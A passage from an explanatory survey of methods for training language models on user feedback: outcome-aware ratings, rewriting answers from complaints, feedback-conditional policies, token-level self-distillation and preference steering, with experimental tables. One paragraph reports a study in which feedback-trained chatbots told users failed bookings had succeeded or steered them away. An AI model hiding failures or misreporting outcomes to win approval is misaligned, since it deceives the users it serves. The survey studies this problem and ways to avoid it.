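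The effect on the assistants is less clear than one might expect from the 80% figure. The larger assistant's performance on airline tasks collapsed when it learned from reactions and improved slightly when it learned from the true outcome. But training on the true outcome also lowered its overall score, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of the successes it learned from were airline tasks. Training on reactions lowered the score to 4%, but with three runs each, the gap between 13% and 4% could be due to chance. The smaller assistant ended with a slightly higher overall score when trained on reactions than when trained on the true outcome. Kongsilp ran no untrained assistant alongside them for comparison.

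The "true outcome" is also open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues used τ²-bench's predecessor, which checks the database in a similar way. Their human participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have overlooked a failure, but the check requires an exact match and can reject a valid alternative solution. Some of the failures that Kongsilp's customers praised may therefore have been acceptable work.

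*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether seeing the outcome changes users' verdicts. Simulated users judged assistants that carried out tasks on copies of real websites. In 800 runs that failed the automatic check, the users at first believed 56% of the tasks were done, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of these failures were not the assistant's fault, because the user had asked it to stop before the final step. In a group of failures without such requests, users believed the task was done in 55% of cases when the assistant had misreported the outcome and 41% when it had not.

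An assistant can earn approval by hiding its failures. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on user feedback produced this behaviour in simulated conversations about bookings. When the booking tool returned an error, the trained chatbot told the user the booking had succeeded or tried to steer the user away from booking.

One remedy is to collect feedback after the user knows the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants on the preferences of a simulated customer. For one assistant, the customer judged the conversation immediately. For the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as a television that lacked the required resolution. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the assistants, rate it from 1 to 5, learn whether their purchase met the requirements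 they had been given, and rate it again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost no help in telling which assistant served people better. Real people gave these ratings deliberately, so the problem is not confined to polite remarks or simulated users. For a booking assistant, the equivalent would be to ask the user after the appointment. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by simulating the outcome, which was easy in their shop because a table listed every product's features. They expect simple simulated outcomes to work less well when the consequences of advice unfold over many steps.

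## Training on what the feedback says instead of its polarity

A rating that a user gives after seeing the outcome is more reliable than an immediate one, but it still records only how good or bad the user judged the response to be. Users often also write what they want changed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chat model whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

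A good classifier labels this reply negative, and the resulting reward of −1 makes the whole answer less probable, including the correct "YES". The model might answer "NO, water is not wet" next. The reply is more informative than the label because it shows that the user objected only to what came after "YES".

### Rewriting answers with the complaint in view

Liu and colleagues, who annotated feedback in chat logs, also tested whether the content of complaints helps a model write better answers. They took 2,000 exchanges in which a program had detected negative feedback, 1,000 from the LMSYS logs and 1,000 from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers to each request, one from the request alone and one from the request, the original reply and the complaint.

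A reward model compared the answers, given either the request alone or the request with the complaint added. The table gives the results for LMSYS, where just over half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the first answer won.

| Comparison | Judge saw the complaint | Judge saw only the request |
|---|---|---|
| New answer from the request alone, against the original | 81% | 86% |
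| New answer using the complaint, against the original | 89% | 61% |
| New answer using the complaint, against new answer from the request alone | 48% | 19% |
| Older model's second attempt, against its first | 58% | 25% |

GPT-4o-mini evidently used the complaints, since the answers it wrote with them did much better when the judge also saw the complaint. Even then, they only tied with the answers it wrote from the request alone. The complaints may have added little useful information because GPT-4o-mini seldom made the older model's mistakes anyway.

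A small change to the example helps explain the 19%. Suppose the user had asked only "Is water wet?" and then added "YES or NO only" in a second message. Someone who had read only the question would find a one-word answer curt, even though it is what the second message asked for.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

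| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, polarity only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, answers from the request alone | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, answers using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
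| WildChat, answers from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Models trained using the complaints scored higher on MT-Bench in three cases out of four but lower on WildBench in all four, once by about 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. In the altered example, the model would learn to give one-word answers to people who never asked for them.

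The polarity-only versions mostly did worse, but the comparison is unfair. They were trained with KTO, which the Qwen Team also used for its coding assistant, and learned only from the older models' replies, while the other versions imitated a stronger model. That imitation probably accounts for most of the gain, since training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests gave the best WildBench scores.

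In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the content of users' feedback without a stronger teacher model. Llama 3.1 8B revised its own replies in light of WildChat users' follow-up messages, and the researchers trained it to prefer each revision to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers rewritten from scratch. OpenAI's o3 then read each test user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer each model's reply to ChatGPT's. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before this training, 46.3% after training on rewrites from scratch, and 52.0% after training on user-guided rewrites.

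The trained versions scored almost the same on two standard tests that weren't tailored to a particular user (34.7% and 35.2% on one, 50.0 and 51.2 on the other). This fits Liu and colleagues' results fairly well. A complaint mostly describes what one person wants, so using it helps when the judge has information about that person. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's replies, which Jin and colleagues replaced with Llama's, so some of the complaints may no longer have applied.

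### Feedback as part of the request

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object to turning feedback into numbers at all. They argue that this loses information, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become 0.8. They add that a remark such as "I'm so happy" has no obvious number, and that rewards are hard to compare across tasks because praise is easier to earn for simple mathematics than for difficult programming.

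Their alternative, the *feedback-conditional policy*, changes the order of events. During training, the model receives a request together with the feedback that an answer later drew, and learns to produce that answer. It would learn that "YES, water is wet" is the kind of answer that leads to "I said YES or NO only". When the model is in use, the developer puts favourable feedback in front of each new request, and the model produces an answer likely to earn it. In the ideal case,

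P(answer given request and feedback) ∝ P(answer given request) × P(feedback given request and answer)

Suppose the starting model answers with a bare "YES" 20% of the time and with the full sentence 80% of the time. Users reply "Perfect" to half of the bare answers and, sarcastically, to 5% of the full sentences. Bare answers that get "Perfect" are then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of all answers, and full sentences that get it are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Asking the model for an answer that gets "Perfect" therefore raises the share of bare answers from 20% to 0.10/0.14, or about 71%. Asking for one that gets "Perfect, just the one word" would raise it further, because hardly anyone says that about a full sentence, even sarcastically.

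A second stage repeats the process with the model's own output. The model is prompted with favourable feedback such as "clear and correct", a reviewer comments on the answer it writes, and the model trains on that answer paired with the new comment. If the reviewer found the answer muddled, the model learns to associate it with "muddled".

Luo and colleagues tested this on reasoning problems with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback and gave the numerical scores for GRPO, a standard method that reinforces the better-scoring answers in a group.

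| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The new method roughly matched the best scalar methods on problems with checkable answers, which is impressive because scalar rewards work well there. Its 0.3-point lead is too small to show that it is better. The method still relied partly on numbers, since GPT-5-nano's scores determined which comments counted as favourable. For the first stage, the researchers also chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question.

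The model learned what the feedback meant. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. After a comment that mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code.

Feedback about length made the second stage of training unstable. When the model aimed for "concise", its answers got shorter, the reviewer approved, and the next round made them shorter still. Luo and colleagues removed such comments, which is reasonable for mathematics, where longer working helps. But a developer whose users write "YES or NO only" could hardly discard every remark about length.

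The feedback was also tidier than what users write. Luo and colleagues assume that it is honest, and GPT-5-nano normally wrote it in the style of a professional reviewer. In a smaller-scale comparison, accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer style of an ordinary user, still well above the untrained model's 27.0%.

### Comparing each word with and without the follow-up

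Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method needs neither a rewritten answer nor a label. It relies on the fact that a model that has read "I said YES or NO only" usually knows what it should have written. The program takes the original answer and computes the probability of each *token* (a word or piece of a word) twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The learning signal is the difference between the logarithms:

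signal for a token = log P(token, with the follow-up in view) − log P(token, without it)

The probabilities below are invented, but they show how this works for the answer about water.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 |

Training uses these numbers instead of the single reward. "YES" becomes slightly more probable and the comma becomes much less probable, which leaves more probability for ending the answer after "YES". A reward of −1 would have made all three tokens less probable. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method *self-distillation* because the model learns from a copy of itself that has more information.

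They trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3 8B on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
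| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small but come from ordinary conversations, without ratings or a stronger teacher. The smaller Qwen3 model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding, and two Olmo models improved modestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret follow-ups. They did not train a model on polarity labels from the same conversations, so the results show that the content of feedback is useful, but not that it is more useful than its polarity.

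The method can also produce almost no signal when a message isn't feedback, without a separate filter. When a user who had requested an email next asked for the product of two numbers, the signal was close to zero for every token because the new question had no bearing on the email. In some other cases, an unrelated message produced a weak positive signal.

### Which corrections last

Even a correctly interpreted follow-up may apply to only one answer. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) note in *UPSHIFT* that it may correct a fact or move the task along without expressing a lasting preference. To find changes that recur, their method records how the model's internal state differs between its first reply and a reply after the user's follow-ups, then averages these differences over many of the user's conversations. Averaging should cancel out changes specific to one topic. The method then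 adds the average to the model's internal state when it answers a new question.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, who each held 60 conversations with the model. Another model, which knew the user's profile, judged answers on new topics. Steering raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, from 1364 to 1605. Steering in the opposite direction gave ratings up to about 240 points lower than steering in the correct direction.

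In a test with five of the users, replacing one user's adjustment with another's lowered scores by only 32 to 72 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changes that most of the simulated users liked. A developer could mistake an improvement after a follow-up for evidence that the system has learned that user's preferences.

### Misread remarks and mistaken users

None of these experiments measured the three sources of error separately. The table gives what follows from the way each method works.

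| Method | Misread remark | Feeling that does not reflect quality | Mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Remains when a program picks out complaints, but the rewriting model can recover the meaning | Reduced, because dismay about a clinic gives the model little to correct | Remains |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Reduced if the developer asks for unambiguous praise | Reduced if that praise concerns the work and not the effort | Remains |
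| Self-distillation | Reduced if the model understands the remark in context | Reduced, because a remark unrelated to the answer gives almost no signal | Remains |
| UPSHIFT | Reduced if misreadings vary between conversations | Reduced if the feeling does not recur | Remains if the mistake recurs |

Self-distillation still depends on the model interpreting feedback correctly, including sarcasm. If the user had replied "Oh good, an essay" and the model interpreted this complaint about length as praise, training could make long answers more probable. The model can use the request and its own answer as context, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no error rate for sarcastic or politely dissatisfied remarks.

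These methods also identify what a remark is about without a separate step like the one in Sumers and colleagues' shape-collecting game, but they can still get it wrong. Liu and colleagues assumed that every complaint was about the latest reply, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

Mistaken users may do more damage when the system learns from their words. Suppose the assistant correctly books Friday the 16th, and the user misreads a calendar and writes, "No, Friday is the 17th." A negative label only makes the correct date less probable, but the words also supply a wrong date to replace it. Models tend to accept such corrections. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, a user's stated answer persuaded models even when it was wrong, and that almost all of the effect came from the answer itself rather than the accompanying disagreement.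 *XYEval* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI agents, which accept users' plausible but misleading suggestions about the cause of a problem.

A complaint that doesn't state an answer can mislead a model too. *Not One Belief* found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not help them repair wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), such a challenge can prompt useful self-correction if the model can write enough reasoning before it answers. A developer could therefore let the model reason before it computes the improved answer, though self-distillation as Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it scores the original tokens directly.

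The experiments with simulated users could hardly have revealed this problem. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, simulated users pointed out errors in mathematical solutions, which raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users' comments came from human annotations of solutions already known to be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how quickly a model adapts to a simulated user's taste. After 200 interactions, the model beat its untrained version in over 95% of comparisons, but they had told the judge to ignore factual correctness.

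When a user sincerely praises a failure, such as a booking that never went through, the praise may contain no useful information. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their training signal is the user's own hidden reward, adjusted by a normalising term. A model trained this way would therefore learn to satisfy the user even if the user is misinformed or wants help with something harmful, and this would happen even if the method worked as intended. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

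### The case for keeping a number

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares scores and content most directly. A language model read each reaction to an AI agent and voted +1, 0 or −1. If the reaction contained a useful correction, the model also wrote a short hint, and the agent learned from how the hint changed the probability of each token. Simulated users wanted detailed grading, friendly comments, or homework without obvious signs of AI writing. The researchers counted the sessions before the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row.

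| Learning signal | Three users sharing one agent | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 14.1 sessions | 21.1 sessions |
| Hints only | 29.7 sessions | 29.4 sessions |
| Both | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |

The score alone beat the hints alone, probably because it was available more often, since a remark like "Thanks, looks good" contains a verdict but no correction. Hints also had to suit the agent. In a test with a larger model, adding randomly chosen hints to the score gave 16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for the score alone and about 12.5 with carefully selected hints. The wishes, such as a minimum length, were simple enough for a program to check, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler ones. The score also came from a model that read the reaction in context, which is a stronger baseline than a sentiment classifier.

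Numerical scores are also useful for checking revisions based on feedback. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. In a separate comparison, training with this filtering raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise write only after feedback. Its objective can weight each revised answer by a scalar reward for how well the answer meets the original request, so training need not reinforce a revision that is worse than the first attempt.

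A scalar is also easier to audit. A developer can draw 200 reactions labelled "positive", have someone read them with the conversations, and count the false accepts. If the error rates are stable, the corrections for noisy rewards apply. With self-distillation, the developer can inspect the signal for individual tokens but has no single label to mark right or wrong. The examples Kleine Buening and colleagues show are easy to interpret.

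Finally, a developer can add a sentiment score to a task-success score, as Feng and colleagues did. For a booking assistant, the task-success score could come from the clinic's calendar and carry the most weight. A user who wrongly insists on the 17th would then still influence how the assistant phrases its replies, but the calendar would determine whether the booking counted as a success.
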